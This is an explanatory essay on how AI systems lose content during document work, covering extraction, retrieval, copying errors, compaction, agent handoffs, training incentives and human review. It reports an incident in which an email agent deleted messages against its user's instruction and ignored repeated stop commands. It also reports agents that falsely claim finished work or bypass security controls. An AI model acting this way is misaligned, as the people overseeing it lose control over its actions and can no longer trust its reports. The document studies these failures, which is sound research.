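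Earlier generations of models did not improve steadily. Peters and Chin-Yee found that most of the models they tested in March 2025, though not GPT-4.5, broadened claims more than models from about a year earlier. They suspect that training on human ratings rewards confident, widely applicable answers over careful ones. *The summary that ate the caveat*, a web guide to summarising documents with AI, describes a test from March 2026 in which ChatGPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Microsoft 365 Copilot summarised a primary text. All the summaries left out the only woman with an active part in it. One text can't establish a trend, but the omission would matter to a historian.

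More recent medical studies still find many omissions. In a companion study published in August 2026, Fox and colleagues ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations and confirmed at least one failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. The largest group of failures was missing or wrong information about allergies and medicines. Lin and colleagues found an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary in hospital summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model than the original GPT-4. The clinicians reviewed only the ten most likely candidate omissions per summary from each detection method, so the full number may be higher.

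Some causes of omission disappear as the technology improves. The tool that Kahl and colleagues studied could handle only 8,192 tokens at a time, input and output together, and 27 of the physicians' comments concerned such limits. One physician complained that the tool had summarised just two notes. Current context windows are more than a hundred times larger. But another physician pointed out that a summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, even though this was in one of the notes the model had summarised.

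## Where content gets lost between the file and the answer

A small context window is only one cause of missing content. The employee's payment condition could have been lost at several points, from the conversion of the Word file to the last tokens of the answer. Researchers can demonstrate some of these losses by comparing a step's input with its output. They have little more than plausible explanations for others, especially those that may begin in training.

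### Pages that never arrive

The example report has about 600 tokens a page. At that density, a document reaches the 110,000-token limit in OpenAI's guide for ChatGPT Enterprise after about 183 pages. The model could reach the last 17 pages of a 200-page contract only by retrieving them from the search index. OpenAI documents this mechanism, but nobody has published how often users run into it. In the extreme case, the model receives no text at all and may answer anyway.

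Retrieval can miss the right passage even when the question is specific. Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VELD-QA*, asked nine models 1,452 questions about PDFs, many of them more than 100 pages long. Human annotators had marked the pages that held each answer. The researchers gave the models either those pages, the three pages that a retrieval program ranked highest, or the whole document. These are the results for four of the models:

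| Model | Marked pages | Three retrieved pages | Whole document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7% | 74.9% | 79.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.2% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.0% | 71.3% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 51.7% | 46.1% |

Every model scored 2 to 19 points lower with retrieval than with the marked pages. Supplying the whole document instead helped only the four strongest models. The models processed documents of more than eight pages in batches and then combined their findings, so that comparison doesn't quite test reading everything at once.

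These questions typically needed less than 2% of a document's pages, whereas reformatting needs all of them. If a system retrieved three pages of the example report and the 240 items were evenly spread, the model would receive 24 of them, and no model could restore the other 216.

### What conversion drops or changes

Li tested what extractors leave out by putting a unique marker string in each place where an Office file can hold text, running ten widely used open-source extractors on the files, and searching the output for the markers. Of the kinds of content visible on the page, 12 were missing from at least one extractor's output: eight in Word, three in Excel and one in PowerPoint. Two of the Word extractors dropped six kinds each, including headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes. Apache Tika, the most complete, dropped one.

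Extractors also alter content. An Excel cell can store 1,000,000 but display it in thousands, so a person sees $1,000. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors output 1,000,000. On a test slide with four text boxes, four of the five PowerPoint extractors put the text in an order that no reader would follow.

Ordinary files contain a lot of content that extraction can lose. In a sample of 2,229 public files, Li found text in the footers of 56% of the Word documents, footnotes in 13% and text boxes in 12%. In 7% of the spreadsheets, at least one displayed value differed materially from the stored one. These figures measure how often such content occurs, not how often it is lost, which depends on the extractor. Many of the footers probably contain only minor details such as a company name.

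A better model can't make up for missing input. Li gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 the extracted text of a manual whose footer stated a maximum pressure of 80 psi. The extractor had dropped the footer, and all three models answered in all ten trials that the manual stated no maximum. When the extracted text included the limit, they always gave it correctly. In another file, the extracted total was a thousand times too large. Claude Opus 5.5 checked it against the individual amounts, but the extractor had passed those on with the same error, so their sum matched the total.

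This is the best-established cause of loss, because only the text differed between the two conditions. It's less clear which products it affects, and how often, because the makers of chat assistants don't document their extractors. In October 2026 Li tested four assistants and four coding agents, and each misread at least one kind of file. Agents that unpacked the file and inspected its parts generally did better than those that relied on standard extraction.

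Li's remedy, a program called Prism, uses the file format's rules to work out what a person would see, including footers and displayed values. This takes about half a millisecond per document. Where the rules don't determine the layout, Prism displays the page in two programs and compares the results, which takes about 12 seconds. On a further set of test files, the three models answered correctly in all 84 trials with Prism's text and incorrectly in all 84 with a standard extractor's text. However, Li built those files around known failures. The fast part of Prism also does not yet cover PowerPoint slides or the text in Excel charts.

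### Reading a long text

A model can have the whole text in its context window and still fail to use parts of it. In 2023, "Lost in the Middle" reported that models were worst at using information in the middle of a long input. That finding is now largely out of date for the strongest models, though it became a common explanation for anything missing from an answer.

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. They gave each model 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document between five positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. They describe models that reason at length before answering as nearly immune.

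Other tests from 2026 still find that position affects accuracy. In *General Decision Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 were least accurate when the evidence was near the middle. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) put the task itself, a school maths problem, in the middle of 8,000 tokens of other text, and Kimi k2.5 solved only 40% of the problems. Adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models tested to within four points of their normal accuracy. The position of the request may therefore matter more than the position of the content.

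*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) shows mathematically that the design of these models favours the beginning and end of the input even before training. That may explain why the tendency exists, but the small differences in GPT-5.2 suggest that developers can largely overcome it.

Length itself has a more consistent effect. In *WildTrace* (2026), which tests reasoning over whole documents, most models did best on the shortest texts and declined gradually as the texts grew. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared human and AI summaries of scientific papers. The human summaries were more informative and more faithful, and between the shortest third of the papers and the longest, their lead tripled in informativeness and roughly doubled in faithfulness. A legal agent in *Parthenon Law* (2026) also passed fewer tasks as the source documents grew. Giving it a prepared summary of each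 document did not help, and did the most harm in work on individual facts, where the agent used the summary in place of the source.

The task matters too. *LEAPS* (2026) found that as inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, recall of stated information stayed fairly steady, but tracking something that changed step by step got worse. Reformatting an untouched report is closer to recall, while merging three drafts that revise one another is closer to tracking.

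Good scores on long documents are weak evidence that a model can do either job, because a model can pass many of these tests by reading selectively. In *You don't need long context* (2026), agents that opened only parts of the input matched or beat models that received all of it on almost all of seven long-input tests. A model that can find one clause in a thousand pages can still be unreliable when asked to return every clause in a thirty-page document.

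### Copying the text out again

In regeneration, the model has to reproduce each word it read. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with contracts, scientific articles, program code and random strings. For the contracts, a model had to find the requested clauses and return them verbatim in a structured format. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the larger models tested, got 56% of the answers exactly right. The other 44% may include wrong clauses and formatting errors as well as copying errors. The other two larger models were budget versions from OpenAI and Google, whose best models were not tested.

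The researchers also measured how narrowly a copying error happens. At each step the model gives every possible token a score, and the margin is

Δ = score of the correct token − score of its strongest rival.

In these tests the software always chose the token with the highest score, so an error occurred in the middle of a passage when Δ fell below zero. Δ was large for most correctly copied tokens, and errors clustered where it was close to zero. In these errors, the software chose a plausible but wrong token, kept copying past the end of the passage, or stopped too soon.

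In one case, Qwen3-8B had to return a laboratory procedure from an article. It stopped after the first sentence, because the full stop was a plausible place to end, and left out "Control cells were transfected with empty vector." The payment condition could disappear in the same way. If the model gives a full stop a slightly higher score than "if" after "within 30 days", the sentence ends without the condition and is still grammatical.

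Zhang and colleagues then trained a small add-on that adjusted the scores mainly in such close cases. Across three small models, the share of exact copies rose from 52% to 70%. The increase is good evidence that narrow margins cause many of the errors, at least in small models.

Larger models also fail at copying when the text is repetitive. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to reproduce long strings of two symbols and to turn lists of 200 to 500 measurements into Python lists. All three failed on many inputs, and their accuracy often fell well below 50% on longer ones. They did worse as the strings became more exactly repetitive. In *Copying Under Repetition* (2026), models that copied random strings accurately also failed on repeated ones. When asked to copy 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5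 sometimes returned too many, sometimes too few and sometimes none.

Wen and colleagues suggest an explanation. A program copying the 500th word would look up the 500th word of the source. A language model seems to rely partly on a different method, in which it looks for the place in the source that matches the last few words it wrote and continues from there. Suppose a contract contains these two clauses:

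```
4.2  Payment falls due within 30 days if the buyer has accepted the goods.
9.1  Payment falls due within 30 days.
```

When a model copying clause 4.2 reaches "30 days", the same phrase also appears in clause 9.1. If the model continues from clause 9.1, it omits the condition that follows in clause 4.2.

The evidence for this explanation comes from small models that the researchers trained. One of them relied partly on position and partly on matching words, and when it failed to copy correctly, it picked up wrong tokens near the right place. The researchers also proved that a model with only two layers can in principle copy by position up to a certain length, so the failure seems to come from what models learn rather than what they could represent. That commercial models lose clauses this way is still a conjecture. Ordinary prose is much less repetitive than the test strings, though contracts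 and tables are quite repetitive.

Unusual wording may also be more easily lost, though this too is a conjecture. Training on ordinary text makes common phrases more probable, so an unusual phrase should have a smaller lead in probability over the alternatives. If a contract sets a deadline of 31 days, for example, the model might write the more familiar "30 days" instead. Zhang and colleagues found that plausible tokens replaced correct ones, but they did not test whether the replacements were generally more common.

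*Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that even very small error rates add up over a long copy. With one error per 100,000 tokens (an invented rate), a copy of the 18,000-token report would have about an 84% chance of being perfect. Errors may also become more frequent as a model has more to write. *Every Edge Needs a Quote* (2026), a paper on a database of healthcare software, reports that 6 in 100 of its model's quotations were spliced together when the model reported one finding at a time, and 15 in 100 when it reported four to seven. Harder source pages might account for part of that increase.

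Patch edits avoid these errors in every line they don't change, but DELEGATE-52 showed that a model with file tools may still write out the whole file.

A long document can also exceed the output limit. Anthropic's current models can write 128,000 tokens in one response, enough for about 213 pages of the example report, minus whatever the model uses for reasoning. If the model condenses the last chapters to make them fit, it loses content silently.

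### Compaction

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". Yue explained in a post, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, that this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which replaced the earlier history with a summary that left out her instruction. The agent started deleting. Yue sent it four messages in four minutes, the last "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on until she stopped it on the computer where it was running.

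Accounts differ on whether the agent deleted the emails. According to the OECD incident monitor's entry *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), it deleted hundreds. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only a reported attempt to delete them. The explanation of the cause rests on Yue's own account. She had earlier removed instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files, and in a follow-up that appears in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she wrote that she might have missed one. The lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her messages to stop.

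*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment based on the incident. An agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b was told to suggest which emails to delete from an inbox, but not to delete them. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary no longer contained the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so a model can also break a rule that is still in its context window.

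The same team inserted instructions into long conversations and checked whether summaries of those conversations kept them. On average, the summaries kept 17%. That figure comes mainly from small open models, and the instructions often had nothing to do with the conversation around them. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 7% and 98%, depending on the type of conversation.

Losses are smaller but still substantial in real work. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 sessions of people working with a coding agent. The users had given 269 instructions before compaction, and the next summary kept 81%. It lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 37% of those about what to leave alone.

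This pattern is a problem for document work because "change nothing else" is an instruction about what to leave alone. After an agent has restyled four chapters of the report, its summary might correctly list chapters 5 to 7 as the remaining work but omit the instruction to keep the wording. The agent could then start improving the text halfway through the report.

Repeated compaction makes the problem worse because each summary builds on the one before. In a programming task with three rules against cheating, the first summary dropped about one rule on average and the tenth dropped about two, even though the harness included an explicit instruction to keep constraints. The losses differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7.

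Yet the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed with the frequency of compaction. Salle and colleagues note that an agent can reopen its files to see what it has built, whereas a user's instruction may exist only in the conversation. To explain the measured loss, they hypothesize that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task and neglects what it needs to continue correctly.

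Content can also be lost when a task needs all of it. Salle and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a GPT-5 agent that used compaction scored 70.5 on a search task but 0.1 on a task whose answers depended on almost every line of the input.

An instruction can also lose its influence without compaction. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes between a rule being deleted and a rule that may have less effect as a conversation grows. Wang and colleagues tested a remedy for deletion in which a small model picks out the user's instructions as they arrive, keeps them in a separate list and adds the list to every summary. More than 90% of the inserted instructions survived, and the main model then followed them in 93% to 96% of cases.

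### Handoffs between agents

Some agents divide a long job among sub-agents, each with its own context window. A sub-agent that reads three chapters reports back with a summary, which may be all the main agent has to work from. The job as a whole is still a preservation task, but the sub-agent has to select what to include in its summary.

A weaker sub-agent can lose details that the main agent would have caught. In one experiment in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026), a strong model read a set of files itself and in all 180 runs noted a sign that one record was unreliable. When a weaker model read the files for it, only 96 of 180 reports mentioned the sign.

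Passing on everything can make the result worse. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, gave sub-agents the evidence for a task, a useful earlier conclusion and up to 32 copies of an outdated one. With 32 copies, a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, scored 19 points lower than with the evidence alone. Somewhat larger models still did well when they could compare the outdated conclusion with the useful one, but without the useful one they too usually followed the outdated one.

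Leaving out the outdated conclusion raised average accuracy on all three sets of tasks, by 7 to 21 points. But the researchers knew which conclusion was outdated, and an agent handing over a half-finished contract may not. If the delivery date has moved from 12 May to 12 June, including both dates in the handoff can bring the old one back into use, while cutting the handoff too short can lose the reason for the change.

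### What training rewards

Language models first learn to predict text, and developers then train them to give answers that people or grading programs rate highly. Neither stage necessarily penalizes a single missing clause very much.

In the first stage, training reduces the average loss per token,

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln P(yₜ),

where T is the number of tokens and P(yₜ) is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model copying the 18,000-token report gives every correct token a probability of 100%, except that it gives "if" only 50%. Its average loss is 0.69/18,000, or about 0.00004, which is almost perfect. But if the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, half of the copies will lose the payment condition. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures* makes this point in general terms, and it follows from the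 mathematics.

The effect of the second stage is more speculative. The same paper suggests that rewarding helpful and concise answers may teach models to shorten or restructure long, repetitive text, but did not test this. Graders may also fail to notice missing content and reward an answer that looks complete. In Fox and colleagues' study, judges that read clinical notes as a whole often failed to prefer the complete note to the damaged copy. Graders like these would reward completeness only weakly, and if the damaged copy also read more smoothly, they could favor it.

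These judges were not training a model, and companies rarely publish how they grade answers in training. To confirm the suspicion, someone would have to train two copies of a model with graders that differ only in how well they detect omissions, and compare what each one leaves out.

There is better evidence that training can reduce copying errors. The three small models in Zhang and colleagues' study returned an average of 14% of the contract clauses exactly before further training, and 95% after training on examples of the task. Part of the gain must have come from learning the required format. Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, one of the same three models, to copy strings of two symbols, but it still failed on their tests.

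## Why people overlook missing content

Whatever a model loses on the way, the employee can still notice it before the report goes out. People often don't, and the usual explanation has four premises:

- Nothing in the result marks the place where something is missing.
- Readers judge a document by how well it reads and how tidy it looks.
- Most results are fine, so readers stop expecting errors.
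- Hardly anyone goes back to the source.

If all four hold, the payment condition stays missing, because the reader has no cue in the text and no reason to look elsewhere. The experimental evidence for the four is uneven.

### Looking for something that isn't there

Even in very simple tasks, people find it harder to notice that something is missing than that something is present. In a well-known visual-search experiment, people found a circle with a line through it just as quickly among many plain circles as among few. When they had to find a plain circle among circles with lines, each additional circle made the search longer, apparently because they had to inspect the circles one after another.

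Absence is also harder to learn from than presence. Pigeons pecking at a lighted key learned faster when a black dot signalled food than when the dot signalled that no food would come. Psychologists call this the feature-positive effect, and it occurs in adult humans too. In *Identity Relation Can Serve as the Distinguishing Feature* (McCann, Dykeman and colleagues, 1986), adults worked out which cards with letters on them were correct. They needed significantly fewer trials when the correct cards had two matching letters than when the correct cards had no match.

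Consumer researchers describe a related habit, omission neglect, in which people judge a product by the information they are given and ignore what the seller left out. According to *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, alerting people to a possible gap reduces the error.

Someone searching for a plain circle knows what to look for, but the employee reviewing the report may not remember that payment depended on acceptance. The employee does have the old report, though, and can look up each of its items in the new one.

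If absence itself were the main obstacle, reviewers should catch fewer omissions than other errors. Two experiments with doctors found no such gap. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which primary care physicians reviewed AI drafts with planted errors. The physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. (Language models, by contrast, detect omissions much less well than additions.)

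Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, had 12 radiologists look for errors in 100 Chinese emergency reports, half of which contained planted errors. Each radiologist had 12 omissions and 8 insertions of wrong words to find. Together, they caught 89 of 144 omissions (62%) and 60 of 96 insertions (63%). These omissions were comparatively easy to find because a careful reader needed no other document. In one example of the type, the findings describe thickened sinus lining and fluid, but the conclusion reads "Normal study". With so few errors of each kind, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference between the two detection rates.

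These results weaken the idea that missing content is uniquely hard for people to notice. A reader who doesn't compare the draft with the record may find a wrong dose no easier to spot than a missing one.

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians finished discharge notes that a model had drafted. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied, and all but the least experienced physician removed the passage. An audit of 50 drafts also found six omissions. The same physicians had written notes by hand for those six cases, and 21 of these 36 notes left out the same item as the draft. The researchers infer that the omitted items were probably unimportant. But the physicians may instead tend to overlook the same things that the model omits, which would make it hard for them to notice what a draft lacks.

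### Text that reads well

There is little direct evidence that polished writing makes readers less careful, though the effect seems obvious. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) states that fluent explanations make a model's advice more credible. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research on office work in which people given fluent assistance felt they understood a lot when they had learned the least. Neither finding concerns missing content. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent language makes people defer more to a model, but reports that no study it identified tested this directly.

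A direct test would give reviewers smooth and clumsy versions of a document with the same omission, and compare how many people notice it in each. The same design would work for layout. The management consultants' coherent but wrong recommendations show that well-written text can have incorrect content, but the graders in that experiment weren't looking for errors that the writing might have hidden.

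*Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes an AI-generated review that seemed competent at first. On closer examination, a version based on papers that people had selected had left out eleven of them. The omission is easy to find by checking the review against the list of assigned papers, but a reader without that list would have seen a competent review of a somewhat smaller field.

### Trust that builds up

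People miss a larger share of rare targets, such as weapons in luggage X-rays, than of common ones. After seeing many images without a weapon, they expect the next one to be harmless too. People who supervise machines become complacent in a similar way. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, names complacency as one reason autopilots did not eliminate plane crashes.

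Complacency is closely related to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated result without looking for contrary evidence. The article cites a study in which clinicians accepted a wrong automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. As a result, some patients received drugs they did not need.

*Augmentation or erosion?* considers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of the effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

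| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had the image in front of them the whole time, so easy access to the source doesn't guarantee an independent judgement. The experiment can't show how much the ten correct suggestions contributed, because every reader saw them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though, early experience with a system strongly shapes how people use it later. After the opening phase, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, so the experiment demonstrates deference to a system that is often wrong rather than inattention to one that is seldom wrong.

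Failures are not always rare, either. In the study by Lin and colleagues, two clinicians agreed on at least one meaningful omission in 24 of 25 AI-written hospital summaries. Errors are fairly common in human work as well. When Shen and colleagues ran a language model over 800 real radiology reports that nobody had yet reviewed, it found 117 true errors, 56 of them omissions. Errors that nobody notices still seem rare, which is enough for people to become complacent.

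### Going back to the source

There is little direct evidence on how often people reread a source after receiving an AI version of it. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026), 30 people used a social science search engine with and without AI summaries of the results. They clicked on slightly fewer results with the summaries, but the difference is only descriptive, and choosing which papers to open is a different task from checking a document.

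There is better evidence on the effect of effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. People corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and those with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer.

Comparing two long documents takes a lot of work. In a small study by Bedi and colleagues, three clinicians checked AI summaries against their sources and averaged 8.4 seconds per source sentence. If the example report's 13,500 words form 675 sentences, checking it at that pace would take about an hour and a half. An employee who delegated the job to save time has an obvious reason to skip the check.

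Even a reviewer who goes back to the source may miss a lot. Working without aids, the three clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions on average (70%, 63% and 20% individually). These figures depend on a contestable definition of an omission, because GPT-5 decided which missing sentences counted, and its list included only 15% of the sentences the clinicians marked as important and missing. The clinicians also co-wrote the paper and knew they were looking for omissions.

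Professionals do not accept everything a model writes. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed how 75 health professionals in New York used AI drafts of replies to patients, and found that overall use was 19.4%. But people can reject a draft for its tone or length without checking it against anything, so a low rate of use is weak evidence of careful reading.

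### When a better system lets more errors through

The number of damaged documents that reach a recipient depends on both the system and the reviewer. If p is the share of documents with an error, and d is the share of those that the reviewer catches, the share that slips through is

p(1 − d).

Suppose a company replaces a system that damages 20% of its reports with one that damages 5%. Reviewers caught 80% of the old system's damaged reports, but they trust the new one and catch only 10% of its damaged reports.

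| In 1,000 reports (illustrative) | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged by the system | 200 | 50 |
| Caught by reviewers | 160 | 5 |
| Sent out damaged | 40 | 45 |

The share sent out damaged rises from 4% to 4.5%, although the new system makes a quarter as many errors.

The reviewers are unlikely to discover this because they see only the errors they catch, which occur in a share p × d of reports. That share fell from 16% with the old system, which was enough to make checking feel worthwhile, to 0.5% with the new one. Anyone who judges the new system by that experience will think it is ten times as reliable as it is.

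There is a limit to how far this can go. Even if nobody checks anything, the share that slips through can't exceed p. The new system can therefore do worse overall only if its error rate is higher than the old system's slip-through rate:

p(new) > p(old) × (1 − d(old)).

In the example, a new system that damaged fewer than 4% of reports would have been an improvement even with no review. Complacency can do less harm where review was already weak. If reviewers catch a third of the errors, as Biro's physicians did at best, two-thirds already remain in the final documents. Any system that cuts errors by more than a third will then produce better final documents, even if reviewers catch none of the remaining errors.

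None of these experiments shows such a reversal. To test for one, researchers would have to give comparable reviewers drafts with different error rates, for long enough that habits could form, and count the errors left at the end. Shen and colleagues deliberately made errors common, and the mammogram experiment used one error rate for everyone. Given the research on rare targets and complacency, d probably falls when p falls. Whether it ever falls far enough to cancel the gain is unknown, and a drop from 80% to 10% would be extreme.

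People can also miss a larger share of errors even if their trust in the AI stays the same, because the stronger models in DELEGATE-52 mostly altered content instead of deleting it, and alterations are harder to notice.

### Severe failures that are hard to notice

The formula counts all errors alike, though some do far more harm than others. Users of AI agents expect the most harmful errors to be the least obvious, according to *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026).

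The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, most of them devoted to AI models or coding tools. With a language model's help, they identified 6,623 cases where an agent handled a delegated task in a way its user did not expect, and sorted them into 23 categories. In one case, an agent reported that it had finished updating 15 files, but the user later discovered that it had missed one of them.

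Seventy-three experienced users then read short scenarios based on such posts. Each person rated five of 23 failure categories from 1 to 5 for how serious the failure was and how easy it would be to notice. More serious failures tended to be rated harder to notice, though there were many exceptions. The rank correlation between the average ratings was −0.61, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites, so one ranking accounts for about 37% of the variation in the other. The failures rated both serious and hard to notice included bypassing security controls and reporting actions that the agent never took. False reports matter in document work because an agent may wrongly say that the content is unchanged.

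These ratings are opinions about written scenarios, and nobody measured whether the participants would have noticed the failures in practice. Familiarity may explain part of the pattern, because people who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible. Lost content was not a separate category, and only 14 to 17 people rated each category. Two-thirds of the participants were between 25 and 34, and 77% worked in software engineering or research.

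Another result helps explain why users underestimate failures. Before seeing any scenarios, the participants had to recall a case in which an agent let them down, and only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later rated that category had experienced it. How often participants recalled a kind of failure was unrelated to how many of them had experienced it. If experienced users forget failures they noticed, their general impression of a system is a poor basis for deciding how carefully to check its work.

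### Whether training, time and a side-by-side view help

Reviewers might do much better under better conditions. Experience is associated with higher detection. In the study by Shen and colleagues, senior radiologists caught 75% of the omissions, the middle group 67% and residents 44%. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. But years of practice bring much more than skill at checking, so a short course might not have the same effect.

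Six of the 12 radiologists worked under conditions meant to match those of a language model that first receives six example reports. They caught 70% of all the errors, compared with 59% for the other six. They caught many more confusions of left and right (92 of 108, compared with 66 of 108), but almost the same number of omissions (45 of 72, compared with 44 of 72). Examples may help more with errors that have a recognisable form than with omissions, but the groups were small and consisted of different people, so these results are far from proof.

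Having the source alongside probably helps too. Clinicians in the study by Bedi and colleagues found 50.4% of the omissions that way, a figure Fox and colleagues regard as an optimistic upper bound, while physicians in Biro's study found a quarter to a third. The two groups had different tasks and documents, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of showing the source. None of these experiments compared reviewers who had different amounts of time.

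Changing the order of work can also help. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on an AI's recommendation when they had to make their own decision before seeing it. Explanations from the AI could increase over-reliance, but they reduced it when checking the answer was easy compared with doing the task alone.

Bedi and colleagues tested a more specific aid. In about half of the 75 reviews, a program marked source sentences that the summary had probably left out. Clinicians themselves marked 60.3% of omissions with the aid and 50.4% without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The share with the aid was 79.0% when it included omissions that the program flagged but the clinicians did not mark. Reviews with the aid took no longer, at just over 11 minutes each.

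The clinicians independently marked only about half of the flagged sentences, and most flags were false alarms by GPT-5's standard. The omission rate fell by about 12 percentage points, with or without the flags, in the 70 summaries that GPT-5 reassessed after the clinicians edited them.

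## Whether a model can report its own omissions

Because people often overlook a lost clause, an employee might ask the model, "Did you leave anything out?" The model can answer by estimating how likely a mistake is, describing how it produced the new report, or comparing the new report with the old one. An estimate can be right on average without identifying which report lost content. A description can be false, for instance if the model reports a check it never ran. A comparison can still overlook a missing payment condition.

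### Stated confidence

A model can express doubt by stating its confidence as a percentage or by declining to answer. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' average stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate than it was for earlier models, but that in open-ended work these percentages are no more useful for identifying which attempts failed.

Training can make a model decline to answer much more often. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how models did without web access on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The small model o4-mini got 24% right, got 75% wrong and declined about 1%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right, got 26% wrong and declined about half. The larger gpt-5-thinking still declined only about 5% and got 40% wrong.

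Those questions test memory, and documents raise a different problem. At the illustrative loss rate of 0.1% per item, a perfectly calibrated model would assign the same 79% confidence to every report. A company could use that figure to decide whether to check its reports, but the employee couldn't use it to decide which report to check or where to look.

A model may also detect a problem and not report it. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes models that detect when a question lacks necessary information but continue reasoning and give a definite answer. With further training, the models detected missing information and declined to answer more often, but they still declined less often than they detected the problem.

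### Comparing the two versions

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 4,302 text comparisons. In each one, the model received an original text and a copy from which the researchers had removed about a tenth of the lines or numbers, and had to list what was missing. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers, and code changes from GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Each pair averaged only 5,000 tokens in total.

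The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of listed lines that really were missing) with recall (the share of missing lines that the model listed):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a poem is missing 20 lines and the model lists 16, 12 of them correct, precision is 75%, recall is 60% and F1 is 67%. A model that returned the whole original would have perfect recall but an F1 of only about 18%.

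| Model | Average | Poems | Numbers | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 71.2 | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 69.6 | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
| o3-mini | 60.7 | 65.0 | 78.1 | 38.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7 | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 |

No model scored above 40 on code changes, although a short conventional program could solve every task in the test.

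Finding added text was much easier. The researchers inserted lines from the Harry Potter books into the poems and code at the same rate, and the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code. Their scores on omissions were 56.9% lower on average. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a sentence about Harry Potter stands out in code even to someone who has never seen the original.

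Fu and colleagues suggest an explanation based on attention, which lets a model give more weight to some tokens in its context window than to others. Attention can pick out the tokens of an added line, but a removed line leaves no tokens in the edited copy, so the model has to find a line in the original that has no counterpart.

To test this, they marked each gap with the words "missing line". The average score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and that of Llama 4 Maverick from 40.2 to 62.1. These gains fit the explanation but don't prove it, because the markers also reveal the location and number of the gaps, which would help any reader. The employee can't use this fix, because placing a marker requires knowing where the gap is.

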